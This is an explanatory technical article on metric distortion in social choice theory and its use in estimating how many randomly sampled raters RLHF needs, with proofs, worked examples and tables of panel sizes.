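# How many randomly sampled raters does it take to approximate a population's preferred AI output? Metric distortion and its limits

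## What is metric distortion, and how does it apply to people who rate AI outputs?

Metric distortion is a measure from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. It is the worst possible ratio between how much a population dislikes the option a procedure picks and how much it dislikes the option that would have suited it best. The measure is called "metric" because it assumes that each person's dislike of an option behaves like a distance. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means that people can dislike the pick twice as much as the best option. Researchers developed the measure to compare voting rules and later used it to ask whether a small random group, such as a citizens' assembly, decides well on behalf of everybody else.

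AI developers make a similar substitution when they train chatbots on the judgements of raters, people who compare or score AI outputs, and then release the chatbots to a far larger population. If developers drew raters at random, how many would they need for the raters' favourite output to be close to the population's favourite?

### How raters' judgements become a trained system

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) summarize the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A language model produces two outputs for the same prompt and a rater picks the better one, though some variants ask for a ranking or a score. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. This model is typically a neural network that gives any output y a number r(y). They then use reinforcement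 learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs get high rewards.

The fitting step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Developers search for the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

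The result is a single reward for each output, even if the raters want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the rewards as the tastes of a "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain the pooled comparisons but may not match those of any real person.

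Developers cannot ask everyone a system will affect, so they ask a few people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller group whose feedback leads to roughly the same result as asking everyone. In the projects they list, the raters came from Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and similar services. Such pools are typically convenience samples that over-represent some demographic groups, according to Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. How many raters to ask is a separate problem from how to find them. The definitions below address only the number, and assume the raters are a random sample of the population.

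### Costs, panels and distortion

Take a population N of n people and a list of m options, say m candidate replies to one prompt. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, place the people and the options together in one space with a distance d. Person i's cost for option x is d(i, x), and lower is better. Distances are never negative, and they obey two axioms:

- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
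- The triangle inequality: d(a, b) ≤ d(a, c) + d(c, b), so a direct route is never longer than a detour.

Only the distances between people and options count as costs. For those, the axioms come down to one restriction, which follows from applying the triangle inequality twice:

d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, x)

Suppose Ann and Bo both like reply y, and Bo also likes reply x. The metric assumption then implies that Ann cannot detest x. If Ann's cost for y and Bo's costs for x and y are each 1, Ann's cost for x is at most 3. The guarantees depend heavily on this assumption about people, which can look doubtful in some cases. For example, Ann may hate something in x that Bo never noticed.

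The social cost of an option is the sum of everyone's costs:

SC(x) = Σ d(i, x), over all i in N

A panel P is a group of k people from the population. Its choice, c(P), is the option with the smallest summed cost for the panel's own members, and the population's best option is c(N), by the same rule with everybody included. Under uniform sampling every group of k people is equally likely to form the panel. Expected distortion is then

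sup over d of E[SC(c(P))] / SC(c(N))

where E averages over the random draw and "sup" takes the worst arrangement of people and options that the axioms allow. The arrangement comes first and the draw second, so nobody can tailor a nasty arrangement to the panel that happens to come up. Worst-panel distortion drops the averaging and takes the unluckiest panel as well:

sup over d and P of SC(c(P)) / SC(c(N))

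The papers call these "ex ante" and "ex post" distortion, and the two can differ greatly. Caragiannis and colleagues imagine k people who sit exactly on option a while the other n − k sit on option b, one unit away. A uniform draw of k people might select everyone on a. That panel would choose a, whose total distance from the population is n − k, while b's is only k. With 1,000 people and a panel of ten, the ratio is 99. But the chance of drawing those ten is about 1 in 2.6 × 10²³, so this case barely affects the average.

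### A worked example with ten people and three options

Caragiannis and colleagues illustrate the definitions with ten people and three options, which they draw as a graph. The table below instead places the people and options on a line, a reconstruction that reproduces every number the paper gives for the example.

| People | Position | Cost of option 1 (at 0) | Cost of option 2 (at 11) | Cost of option 3 (at 15) |
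|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 each | 11 each | 15 each |
| 3 and 4 | 10 | 10 each | 1 each | 5 each |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 to 10 | 14 | 14 each | 3 each | 1 each |
| Social cost | | 101 | 39 | 49 |

Option 2 is best for the population, at 39. A panel of persons 1 and 2 would choose option 1, which is at distance zero from both of them but far from everyone else. The ratio is 101/39, or 2.59. A panel of persons 5 and 8 would choose option 2, for a ratio of 1.

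There are 45 possible panels of two. All 17 that include person 1 or person 2 choose option 1, the 10 drawn entirely from persons 6 to 10 choose option 3, and the other 18 choose option 2. The average social cost is (17 × 101 + 18 × 39 + 10 × 49)/45, or about 64.6, which is about 1.66 times the social cost of 39 that the whole group's own choice would have had.

That figure depends heavily on how ties are broken. Twelve of the 17 panels that choose option 1 are indifferent between options 1 and 2, and the paper breaks ties in favour of option 1. If ties went to option 2, the average ratio would fall to about 1.23 (a calculation from the reconstructed layout that is not in the paper). Both figures are for this one arrangement of people. Expected distortion is the worst such average over all arrangements, so it is an upper bound, and the average for a typical prompt may be well below it.

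### From voting rules to citizens' assemblies

The word "distortion" first described a different loss. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, studied elections in which each voter has exact utilities but submits only a ranking of the candidates. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues of the first 15 years of this work, gives an example with n voters and two options. Half the voters slightly prefer a, with a utility of about ½ for either option. The other half have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. The ballots are tied, so a voting rule may pick a, for a total utility of about n/4, even though b would have given about 3n/4.

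In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl replaced unrestricted utilities with distances between voters and candidates. Economists had long modelled voters and candidates as points on ideological axes, with each voter preferring the closest candidate. In the utility version, the ratio has no upper limit in general, and it grows with the number of candidates even when every voter's utilities have the same total. With distances, several voting rules keep the ratio below a fixed constant however many candidates there are.

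Metric distortion treats opinions as distances, an assumption that Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) admit in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* "may still feel like a curious choice". They argue that nobody has to know the space, because a rule with low distortion does nearly as well as possible in every space that fits the ballots. This addresses uncertainty about which distances are right, but it doesn't help if people's actual dissatisfaction with outputs can't be represented as distances at all.

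The third step came from the study of sortition, the random selection of citizens' assemblies such as Ireland's on abortion. In 2021, Reshef Meir and colleagues analysed the distortion of random panels on yes-or-no issues. Caragiannis and colleagues extended the question to any number of options and any metric. In their setting, only a random panel takes part, but its members know exactly how strongly they feel, whereas the 2006 work assumed that every voter took part and that the strength of their preferences was unknown. The main theorem gives a sufficient panel size that depends on m and the desired accuracy but does not grow with n.

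### Who proposed distortion for AI feedback

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) proposed distortion as one way to evaluate preference models but warned against applying it unchanged. In an election, there are finitely many voters and candidates, ballots tend to cover all the candidates, and theorists can assume that voters report without error, so it makes sense to compute a worst case over voters' hidden utilities. None of these conditions holds in RLHF. Dai and Fleisig suggested adapting distortion, for instance by giving some features of a text more weight than the ratings reveal. A rater may like both longer answers and answers free of gender stereotypes, but care much more that the system learns to avoid stereotypes.

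*Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) worked out metric distortion for voters who choose with some randomness, including Bradley–Terry choices. Gölz and colleagues then gave what they believe is the first systematic definition of distortion for alignment methods. Their definition compares average utilities and assumes no distances. It also lets the number of sampled users go to infinity, which isolates the loss that comes from collecting only comparisons. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extend the idea, the former by connecting it to reward learning.

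Sana and colleagues used an assembly-selection algorithm to pick 145 raters of AI outputs who matched US demographic quotas. They trained language models on that panel's preferences and compared the models' behaviour with principles that a representative US panel had written, but they did not measure distortion.

Researchers have studied distortion in AI feedback and, separately, assembly-style panels of raters. Caragiannis and colleagues proved their theorem for citizens' assemblies, so using it to say how many raters AI training needs is an inference that combines the two lines of work. The theorem carries over only as far as the parts of its model match those of AI rating.

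### Matching the model to AI training

| Part of the model | In a citizens' assembly | In AI feedback | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The residents | Everyone whose preferences the feedback should represent | It may include people who never use the system |
| Options | Policy proposals | m outputs for one prompt, or m candidate behaviours | Possible outputs form no fixed list |
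| Cost | Distance from a proposal | How much a person dislikes an output | Nobody observes it directly |
| Panel | The assembly's members | Raters who all judge the same options | Each rater usually sees a small subset |
| Uniform sampling | A lottery among residents | A lottery among the population | Developers recruit whoever is available |
| Panel's choice | A recommendation | The output with the lowest summed cost | Training produces a reward model that must also score new outputs |

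Metric distortion fits best when developers have to make one choice from a short list, such as which of five ways a chatbot should handle requests for medical advice. It fits less well as the task becomes more like ordinary RLHF. Halpern and colleagues list three ways a reward model has to generalize: from the responses raters saw to unseen ones, from curated prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to the population. Panel distortion concerns only the last of these.

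Even assemblies do not draw their members uniformly at random. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes how organisers invite a large random sample, then use an algorithm to select a panel from those who volunteer, subject to demographic quotas.

The largest gap between the theorem and ordinary RLHF is in the information the panel provides. The theorem defines c(P) as the option that minimises the members' total true costs, so finding it would require raters to report honestly, on one common scale, how much they dislike each option. Ordinary RLHF only asks them which of two outputs they prefer. In the ten-person example, persons 1 to 5 prefer option 2 to option 3, and persons 6 to 10 prefer option 3 to option 2. Even with the entire population on the panel, the vote is tied at five each, although the two options' social costs are 39 and 49.

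Asking raters for numerical scores would only partly close the gap. The PRISM dataset, from which Sana and colleagues drew their raters, contains such scores. They compared scores only within a single turn of one rater's conversation, because they did not want to assume that a score means the same thing in other turns or from other raters. They then converted the scores into pairwise preferences. The theorem's panel size therefore accounts for the loss from leaving people off the panel. Purely ordinal feedback causes a further loss, which adding raters does not always remove, as the five-all vote shows.

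## How many raters does the main theorem require?

By Theorem 4 of Caragiannis and colleagues, a uniform panel of order ε⁻² ln(m/ε) raters has an expected distortion of at most 1 + ε, for every metric and a population of any size. Here ε is the loss developers are willing to accept. With ε = 0.1, the expected social cost of the panel's choice is at most 10% above the lowest possible. Most of the practical uncertainty comes from the constant multiplier that "of order" leaves out.

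Improving accuracy by halving ε roughly quadruples the panel. The number of options, m, has a smaller effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.5, going from 2 options to 100 makes the panel about 60% larger. The panel size does not depend on the population size n, for the same reason that an opinion poll of a given accuracy needs about as many respondents in Belgium as in the United States.

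The guarantee is relative to the list of options. If developers shortlist five replies and all five are bad, the theorem only guarantees a choice close to the best of the five.

### Why it is enough to compare options

Estimating every option's social cost from the panel and choosing the lowest is harder than necessary. Suppose one person in a population of 1,000 hates every reply, at a cost of about a million each, while everybody else's costs are between 0 and 10. The estimated social costs will vary enormously depending on whether that person is on the panel. Yet that person may have little influence on which reply wins, because they dislike all of them about equally.

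The triangle inequality makes this precise. Let y be the population's best option and x any rival, and let D = d(x, y) be the distance between them. For every person i,

−D ≤ d(i, x) − d(i, y) ≤ D

A person's costs for two options never differ by more than the distance between the options, however far away the person is. The person with the million-point costs therefore can't influence the comparison more than someone right next to x or y can. If judgements do not behave like distances, this limit no longer applies and the proof fails.

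Computer scientists had already worked on the harder version of the problem, estimating the total distance from one point in a network to all the others. *Average Distance Queries through Weighted Samples in Graphs and Metric Spaces* (2015) uses a sample of order ε⁻² log n for a network of n points. It gives distant points a higher chance of selection so that the sample doesn't miss them. A panel that only has to find the best option doesn't need these weights, which would be hard to set because nobody knows in advance which people are distant.

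### How likely is a panel to prefer a worse option?

The difference between the two social costs is Δ = SC(x) − SC(y). On average, people in the population dislike x more than y by Δ/n. The panel can choose x only if its members, on average, dislike x no more than y. So the panel's average difference must be at least Δ/n below the population's.

Serfling's inequality of 1974 limits the chance of such a miss. It applies to sampling without replacement, which is how a panel is drawn, since nobody can sit on it twice. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate and slightly improve it. If the values in a population lie between a and b, the chance that the average of k draws misses the true average by t or more, in a given direction, is at most

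exp(−2kt² / [(b − a)² (1 − (k − 1)/n)])

The factor with n in it is close to 1 when the panel is a small part of the population, and dropping it only makes the bound more cautious. Caragiannis and colleagues drop it, which is why their panel size doesn't depend on n. Here t = Δ/n, and the values run from −D to D, so b − a = 2D. The chance that the panel prefers x to y is therefore at most

exp(−kΔ² / (2n²D²))

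This would be useless if D could be enormous compared with Δ/n, and here the triangle inequality helps a second time. For each person, D ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y). Adding this up over everybody gives nD ≤ SC(x) + SC(y). If x's social cost is (1 + γ) times y's, then Δ/(nD) is at least γ/(2 + γ), and the chance of preferring x is at most

exp(−(k/2) · (γ/(2 + γ))²)

The bound no longer depends on n or D. If a reply x is 50% worse than the best one, then γ = 0.5 and the bound is exp(−k/50), which is about 1.8% for a panel of 200. For a reply that is only 10% worse, the same panel's bound is about 80%, which guarantees little. But a panel that makes this mistake loses only 10%, so the average loss remains small.

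### Adding up the possible mistakes

With more than two options, the panel could go wrong in many ways, so the proof sorts the options by how bad they are. The cut-offs below reproduce the result's main constants, but other cut-offs would also work.

**Near-optimal options** have a social cost of at most 1 + ε/2 times the optimum. There may be thousands of them, and the panel may be unable to tell them apart, but it doesn't matter which one it picks because each uses at most half of the permitted loss.

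**Moderately bad options** have a cost between 1 + ε/2 and 36 times the optimum. For these options, γ ≥ ε/2, so γ/(2 + γ) ≥ ε/5 when ε ≤ 1. Each one therefore beats the best option with probability at most exp(−kε²/50). Setting k = (50/ε²) ln(144m/ε) reduces this bound to ε/(144m). There are at most m such options, so together they add at most m × 36 × ε/(144m) = ε/4 to the expected distortion. The logarithm of m comes from this step. The probability of a mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of raters, so a modest increase in raters offsets a large increase in options.

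**Very bad options** have a cost more than 36 times the optimum, and Serfling's inequality is too weak to handle them. However bad x is, γ/(2 + γ) stays below 1, so the bound on the chance of choosing x never falls below exp(−k/2), while the cost of x can grow without limit. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of picking an option a trillion times worse than the optimum would ruin the average. The proof needs a bound on the probability that keeps shrinking as the option gets worse.

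The argument counts people who are far from y, the best option. A person is remote if their distance from y is at least D/4. A panel member who isn't remote is closer to y than to x by more than D/2, while a remote member is closer to x by at most D. So x can win only if at least a third of the panel is remote, because with fewer, the rest of the panel outweighs them.

But when x is very bad, remote people are rare. Suppose x costs 401 times as much as y. Then D is at least 400 times the average person's cost for y, and a remote person's cost for y is at least 100 times that average. At most 1% of the population can have a cost that high. Because the panel is drawn at random without replacement, the number of remote people on it follows the hypergeometric distribution. The chance that a panel of 30 includes ten or more people from a group that makes up 1% of the population is below 1 in 10¹².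 Multiplying that chance by 401 still gives a negligible contribution. If x were even worse, remote people would be rarer, and the probability would fall much faster than the cost rises. All the very bad options together add no more than the remaining ε/4.

### The constant and the panel sizes it gives

The preprint of the same paper, *The Metric Distortion of Sortition* (2024), contains an explicit condition on the panel size:

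k ≥ max{ (25/(2ε²)) ln(144m/ε), 3 + 3 log₂(72m/ε) }

rounded up to a multiple of 3. The logarithm to base 2 takes care of the very bad options, and it is the smaller of the two terms in every case below.

The constant 25/2 comes from an error in applying Serfling's inequality. The preprint takes the range of the cost differences to be D, but they can lie anywhere between −D and D, so the range is 2D. The squared range is therefore four times as large, and the proof supports 50/ε² rather than 25/(2ε²). The growth rate is unchanged, but all the sample sizes quadruple.

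The table has both versions. Its last column is from a sharper calculation, explained below, that is not in the paper.

| Options (m) | ε | Size from the printed constant | Size from the corrected proof | Size from the sharper calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 318 | 1,272 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9,957 | 39,828 | 175 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 366 | 1,455 | 120 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 11,103 | 44,412 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 516 | 2,055 | 280 |
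| 100 | 0.1 | 14,847 | 59,388 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 975 | 3,897 | 730 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 26,361 | 105,441 | 13,200 |
| 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.5 | about 58,000 | about 231,400 | about 56,500 |
| 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.1 | about 1.4 million | about 5.8 million | about 1.02 million |

These numbers count raters who all judge the same list of options, and real projects are small by that standard. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected judgements from 10 raters per scenario, out of a pool of 550. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used 3,603 annotators in five countries for its whole dataset. About 40% of those annotators would have to judge the same five options to satisfy the corrected proof for that single choice, even at the very loose ε = 0.5.

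The factor that Caragiannis and colleagues drop from Serfling's inequality matters in a small population. For two options and ε = 0.1, restoring it reduces the corrected sample size from 39,828 to about 8,000 in a town of 10,000 people, but by only about 4% in a country of a million.

### Why the proof overstates the number

The panel sizes are large mostly because the proof treats every moderately bad option as if it were as hard to detect as one only slightly worse than the best and as harmful as one 36 times worse. No option can be both, because a panel can easily reject an option that is 36 times worse, and picking one that is 5% worse does little harm.

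The sharper calculation keeps each loss together with its own probability. It also replaces Serfling's inequality with a stronger form of Hoeffding's inequality, which likewise holds for sampling without replacement. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, use this form for a related purpose. With it, the chance that a panel of k prefers an option that is γ worse is at most

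[4(1 + γ)/(2 + γ)²]^(k/2)

For two options, the expected loss is γ times this chance. With 175 raters, this product peaks at about 0.099, when the rival is about 17% worse than the best option. Rivals closer to the best option cause less loss when chosen, and the panel rarely chooses rivals that are further away. So 175 raters are enough for ε = 0.1, for any metric and any population, and very bad options need no separate argument.

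With more options, the chance that the panel's loss exceeds some level t is at most m − 1 times the same expression with t in place of γ. Integrating this bound over all t, capped at 1, gives an upper bound on the expected loss. For a choice among five ways of handling medical questions, this gives about 120 raters at ε = 0.5 and 2,100 at ε = 0.1. A survey company could recruit 2,100 people, though that is still a lot for one decision.

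This calculation also shows that the printed sample sizes are large enough for ε up to 0.5, although the printed proof doesn't establish this. With a handful of options, they are far larger than necessary. With 10⁵⁰⁰ options, they are close to the sharper figure at ε = 0.5 and about 40% above it at ε = 0.1.

### What if every possible text is an option?

A chatbot has far more than five possible replies. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which also studies how many sampled voters suffice, describes the set of candidates in such settings as "enormous or unbounded". Since the required number of raters depends on m only through its logarithm, we can try counting every possible text as an option.

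Language models build texts out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible texts of exactly 100 tokens. The number of raters required by the theorem depends on the natural logarithm of that count, which is only about 1,151. At ε = 0.5, the printed constant gives about 58,000 raters and the corrected proof gives about 231,400.

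The theorem gives the number of raters but doesn't account for how much work each must do. The panel needs every member's cost for every option, or at least enough information to find the option with the lowest total cost. As options are added, the number of raters grows logarithmically, but each rater's workload grows in direct proportion. With five options, 1,455 raters make 7,275 judgements. With a million options, 3,897 raters would make almost four billion. With 10⁵⁰⁰ options, the task is physically impossible. A trillion judgements per second for every atom in the observable universe, made continuously since the Big Bang, would cover only about 10¹¹⁰ options.

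So in practice, either somebody draws up a shortlist or a model fills in the judgements that no human made. A shortlist makes m manageable, but the guarantee applies only to the outputs on it. If a model fills the gaps, the panel's choice depends on the model's errors as well as on which raters were drawn, and Theorem 4 accounts only for the random sampling of raters.

The count of 10⁵⁰⁰ is also misleading because most of those texts are gibberish and many of the rest hardly differ. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same substantive answer can be given with different wording, order or length. Someone who likes one version will usually like the others about as much. If so, a panel can learn most of what it needs by judging one representative of each group of similar texts, so the number of groups matters more than the number of texts.

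Brustle and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by replacing the number of options with the dimension t of the space that contains the people and options. Roughly, a space has dimension t if any ball of radius R can be covered by at most a constant times (R/r)^t balls of radius r. An ordinary bounded region of t-dimensional space meets this definition. A panel of order ε⁻² t ln(1/ε) raters is then sufficient, even if there are infinitely many options. The proof lays a fine grid over the area around the population's best option and treats the grid points as a finite list. The list has about (1/ε)^t entries, and the logarithm of that number is t ln(1/ε).

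This leaves the options outside the grid, for which Brustle and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants. Suppose the average person's cost for the best option y is 1. With a panel of 33, the chance is at least 99% that the panel's choice is within a distance of 4 from y, so its social cost is at most five times the optimum. This holds for any number of options. If the panel members' average distance from y is less than 2, every option at a distance of 4 or more costs them more than y does. This rules out all the distant options together, without adding up a separate risk for each.

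The dimension result is more plausible for AI outputs than one based on a count of all texts, but it is harder to turn into a number of raters. Brustle and colleagues leave its constant unspecified, and nobody knows whether there is a space in which people's dislikes of chatbot replies lie, or what its dimension would be. The panel still has to find the option it dislikes least among infinitely many.

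### Could a smaller panel be enough?

Theorem 8 of Caragiannis and colleagues is a lower bound showing that, for some arrangements of people and options, a panel smaller than a constant times ε⁻² ln m has an expected distortion above 1 + ε. Together, Theorems 4 and 8 determine how the required panel size grows, at least when m isn't tiny compared with 1/ε, since ln(m/ε) and ln m are then of the same order. Caragiannis calls this panel size optimal in *Two stories about distortion in social choice*, a set of slides about the work. Brustle and colleagues describe the result as tight.

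"Tight" here refers only to the growth rate. Theorem 8 applies when ε is at most 1/30 and there are more than ten million options, so it doesn't cover five replies and a tolerance of 10%. Even at the edge of its range, with ε = 1/30 and just over ten million options, it rules out only panels of up to about 50 raters. For the same case, Theorem 4 gives about 275,600 raters with its printed constant and about 1.1 million with the corrected proof. The lower bound and the corrected upper bound differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so they give little guidance on how many people to hire.

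A simplified example, not from the paper, helps show why more options require more raters. Each person has a cost of 1 for options they like and 3 for options they don't. Any pattern of 1s and 3s is compatible with a metric, because 3 ≤ 1 + 1 + 1. In a very large population, 17 out of every 30 people like the best option, and a different random half of the population likes each of ten million rivals. Each rival's social cost is then about 7% above the optimum.

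If we now draw 1,500 raters, about 850 of them will like the best option, and about 750 will like any particular rival. The chance that a given rival reaches 850 by luck is about one in eight million, but there are ten million rivals, so typically one or so will. The panel ends up with an inferior option slightly more than half the time. The expected social cost is nearly 4% above the optimum, more than the 3.3% that ε = 1/30 allows, so 1,500 raters are too few in this case. The sharper calculation shows that 130,000 are enough, and the true requirement is somewhere in between.

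For two options the range is narrower. Suppose 60% of a large population sits exactly on one option and 40% on the other, one unit away. Choosing the minority's option makes the social cost 1.5 times the optimum. People from the minority make up most of a 15-person panel about 21% of the time, so the panel's expected social cost is about 10.7% above the optimum. Fifteen raters therefore can't guarantee ε = 0.1, but 175 can if they report their true costs.

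## What can a panel of one, three or ten raters guarantee?

A panel of one, three or ten raters is much too small for the near-perfect guarantee of the previous section. But if everyone in the population has the same chance of a seat, the expected social cost of the panel's choice is at most about three times the lowest possible, even with a single rater. Theorem 2 of Caragiannis and colleagues bounds the expected distortion at 3 − 2k/n for a panel of k people from a population of n, however many options there are.

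### Why the limit is three

Let y be the population's best option, x the panel's choice and D the distance between them. Since the panel chose x, its members' total distance from x is no greater than their total distance from y. The triangle inequality gives D ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y) for each member i. Averaging over the panel, D is at most twice the members' average distance from y. The panel can therefore choose an option far from y only if its members, on average, dislike y a lot.

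Each person off the panel has a cost for x of at most their cost for y plus D. The panel members, taken together, lose nothing. So

SC(x) ≤ SC(y) + (n − k)D ≤ SC(y) + 2(n − k) × (the panel's average cost for y)

Everyone is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected value of the panel's average cost for y is the population's average, SC(y)/n. The expected social cost of x is then at most SC(y) × (1 + 2(n − k)/n) = (3 − 2k/n) × SC(y).

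The bound barely improves as the panel grows. In a population of a million it is 2.999998 for one rater and 2.99998 for ten.

For one rater, two options are enough to reach it. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 people sit exactly on y and the last person sits halfway between y and x, a hair closer to x. If the options are one unit apart, y has a social cost of 0.5 and x has one of 999.5. The lone dissenter is drawn once in 1,000 times, and then the choice is 1,999 times worse than the optimum. The average ratio is 2.998, exactly 3 − 2/n. (This example is not in the paper.)

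The same trick fails with three raters, because the other two outvote the dissenter. Caragiannis and colleagues use far more options in their Theorem 3 to show that the bound is also tight for larger panels. A compromise option is at a distance of just over 3 from everybody. Each possible panel also has its own option, at a distance of 3 from its members and 9 from everyone else. Whichever panel is drawn, its members slightly prefer their own option, which has a social cost of 9n − 6k, to the compromise, which has a social cost of just over 3n. The ratio is again close to 3 − 2k/n.

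For panels of ten from a population of 1,000, this takes about 2.6 × 10²³ options, one for each possible panel. If the options are AI replies, every group of ten raters needs a reply that they like marginally better than the compromise and that everyone else detests. A shortlist of five replies can't contain all of those, and for a list that short, the logarithmic bound on the ratio falls towards 1 as uniformly sampled panels grow.

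Giving everyone an equal chance of being selected doesn't ensure that improvement. In another of the paper's examples, half the population is at one point and half at another, and a coin toss decides which half forms the panel. Everyone has a 50% chance of being selected and the panel is very large, yet the expected distortion is close to 2. Recruiting all the raters from one randomly chosen city would carry a similar risk.

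### What if the panel is fixed?

A developer might prefer to keep the same trusted raters and skip the lottery. Theorem 1 shows what this can cost. Put all n people at a distance of 2 from each other, and let option b be at a distance of 1 from everyone off the panel and 3 from everyone on it. Option a is a hair under 5 from the outsiders and a hair under 3 from the panel. The panel chooses a, and the ratio is close to

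(5n − 2k)/(n + 2k) = 5 − 12k/(n + 2k)

With ten fixed raters and 1,000 people, the lower bound is 4.88. A fixed panel cannot match the factor of 3 that one random rater guarantees unless it includes at least a quarter of the population.

The figure of 5 is the favourable case, because Theorem 1 covers rules that pick the panel with full knowledge of how far apart people are. That knowledge doesn't help in this example, where everyone is equally far from everyone else. If developers pick the panel without that knowledge, no constant limits the distortion, because all the raters may happen to be located at an option that is far from everyone else.

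### A 60–40 split

Most disagreements are less contrived. Suppose again that a large population is split 60–40 between two outputs, and that the minority's output has 1.5 times the social cost of the majority's. If the panel picks the minority's output with probability q, the average ratio is 1 + q/2. With one rater, q is 40% and the ratio is 1.20. With three raters, q is 3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³, or 35.2%, and the ratio is about 1.18.

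More generally, if the minority's share is p, the average ratio is 1 + q(1 − 2p)/p. The last two columns of the table are based on the split that makes this ratio largest for each panel size.

| Raters | Chance the minority's output wins at 60–40 | Average ratio at 60–40 | Most damaging split | Average ratio at that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.20 | One dissenter | Just under 2 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.18 | 77–23 | 1.32 |
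| 10 | 27% | 1.13 | 65–35 | 1.15 |
| 11 | 25% | 1.12 | 63–37 | 1.13 |
| 101 | 2% | 1.01 | 54–46 | 1.04 |

Going from one rater to three hardly helps when the population splits 60–40, but it helps a great deal when the minority is small. If a coin toss settles five-all ties, the minority is exactly as likely to win with ten raters as with nine.

Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, work out the three-rater case exactly. The worst case is a minority that makes up (4 − √7)/6, or about 22.6%, of the population. This minority wins on only 13% of panels, but when it does, its option is 3.4 times worse than the best one. The smaller the minority, the more harm it does when it wins, but the less often it wins.

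These ratios assume that everybody sits exactly on an option, which makes the problem easier than the general metric model allows. Suppose instead that 71% of people sit on the best output and 29% sit slightly more than three quarters of the way towards the other one. Two members of the minority can still outvote one member of the majority. But the minority's costs for the best output are now lower, which reduces the optimum and makes a mistake relatively worse. The average ratio with three raters rises to about 1.53. (This calculation is in neither paper, and other arrangements might be worse still.)

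### Many yes-or-no questions

Meir and colleagues study a panel that settles a series of yes-or-no issues by majority vote. For a chatbot, these might be whether it may swear when asked or whether it should volunteer medical warnings. A person's dissatisfaction is the number of issues on which the outcome differs from their view.

A panel's expected distortion is the same whether it decides one issue or a hundred. Expected costs add up across issues, so the overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual issues and can't exceed the largest of them. The three-rater figure of 1.32 therefore holds for any number of issues.

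For a panel of any size k, Meir and colleagues prove an upper limit of 1 + 3.639/√k. This limit shrinks at the right rate as k grows, but it is very loose. For 11 raters it gives 2.10, while the worst split in the table gives 1.13.

One alternative is to weight each panel member by the number of people whose views are closest to theirs. With a single issue, the minority can then win only if nobody from the majority is on the panel, and the worst ratio for three raters falls from 1.32 to 1.04. With many issues, however, a few members can receive nearly all the weight, and the worst ratio is at least 9/8 however large the panel is, whereas an unweighted panel of 1,000 is guaranteed a ratio below 9/8.

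If a procedure selects and weights members by the distances between people and then decides each issue separately, its worst case over many issues is no better than that of a uniform panel with a simple majority vote. This is because, as with the fixed panel, the distances contain no useful information when everyone is equally far from everyone else.

The ratio doesn't depend on the population size n, but the total harm from a given ratio does. By one of their corollaries, if each rater's time has a fixed cost, measured in the same units as people's dissatisfaction, the best panel size grows as n^(2/3). A population 1,000 times larger would justify a panel 100 times larger.

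### Three people and one comparison

A rater can have a low average ratio and still occasionally make a very bad choice. In the example with one dissenter among 1,000 people, a single rater nearly always chooses well, but once in 1,000 draws chooses something 1,999 times worse than the best option. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2020) measures this risk with squared distortion, which averages the square of the ratio and so penalises large mistakes heavily. In the dissenter example, the average ratio is just below 3, but the average squared ratio is nearly 4,000.

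Asking more people for their favourites does not solve the problem. Fain and colleagues prove that if a method uses only people's top few options, its squared distortion grows in proportion to the number of options, even with answers from the entire population. When everyone names a different favourite, these answers don't distinguish an outlier's favourite from one that nearly everybody would accept.

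Their solution, Random Referee, needs one comparison. It draws three people at random, asks two for their favourite options, and lets the third choose between them. With only two options this is a majority vote of three, so the 60–40 split again gives 1.18. It differs from a majority vote when there are many options and the two proposers name ones the referee would never have thought of.

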